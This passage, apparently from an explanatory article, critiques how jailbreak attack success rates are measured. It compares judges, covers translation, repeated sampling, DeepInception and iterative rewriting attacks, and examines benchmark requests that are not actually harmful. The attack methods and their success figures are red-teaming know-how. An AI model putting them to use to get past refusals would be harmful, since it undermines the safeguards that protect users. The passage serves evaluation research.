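Translation falls from first to last because many of the responses did not answer the request. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, which must include at least 21 of those translations.

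This makes the 0.83 for repeated plain requests less certain, since Chouldechova and colleagues used the same classifier. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8. With one try, none of the 50 plain requests succeeded on Llama 2 under any procedure. With 100 tries, the ASR was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers informally judged it to be about 42%. Repeated sampling therefore probably gets past some refusals, but less often than the classifier's 80%.

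Changing the number of tries reversed another ranking. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as judge, DeepInception had an ASR of 32% with one response per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had an ASR of 64% with five searches of up to five rounds each. When the researchers allowed DeepInception five responses and the rewriting attack only one search, the rates became 66% and 16%, respectively. Cutting the searches took away four of the rewriting attack's five starting points as well as most of its tries, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

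The target models ranked in the same order under all three procedures. Vicuna was the easiest to attack on average, and Llama 2 the hardest.

Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance and did not repeat the whole experiment. The drop from 96.0% to 2.7% is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't establish that Qwen3-30B is the best judge. Nobody checked its error rates on these responses, and the same model wrote the persuasive prompts that it ranked first. Some of the disagreement comes from different criteria, because keyword matching only tests whether the attacked model refused.

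### Whether the test requests are harmful

Even if a judge detects compliance perfectly, the ASR is misleading when complying with the requests would do no harm. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. In some categories, models complied with 80% to 94% of the requests without a jailbreak. One request in the adult content category was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this request doesn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

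They also checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Complying would clearly break the policy for one request, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, without giving the details it would need to do it. The reported success rate of over 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that those models broke the policy.

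Harmless requests in a test can also make a defence look less effective than it is. Suppose they make up a quarter of the test and the model answers all of them. If a defence halves the attack success rate (ASR) on the harmful requests, from 40% to 20%, the overall ASR falls only from 55% to 40%.

Comparisons between categories have the same weakness. A model may seem more vulnerable on adult content than on crime only because the test's adult requests are milder. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such a comparison meaningful if the requests come from real use, since the rates then measure how often the model misbehaves in practice.

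### When one example is enough

Much *red teaming*, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, does not need an attack success rate (ASR). A tester may only want to show that a model can produce a certain harmful response, and one example proves it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to ASRs that people use for comparisons. The judge's error rates matter little for a single example, because a person can check the response.

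Failing to find a successful jailbreak is harder to interpret than finding one. If a judge that misses no successes finds none in 392 independent tries on one request, the chance of success per try could still be as high as about 0.76% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with another 392 tries would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.
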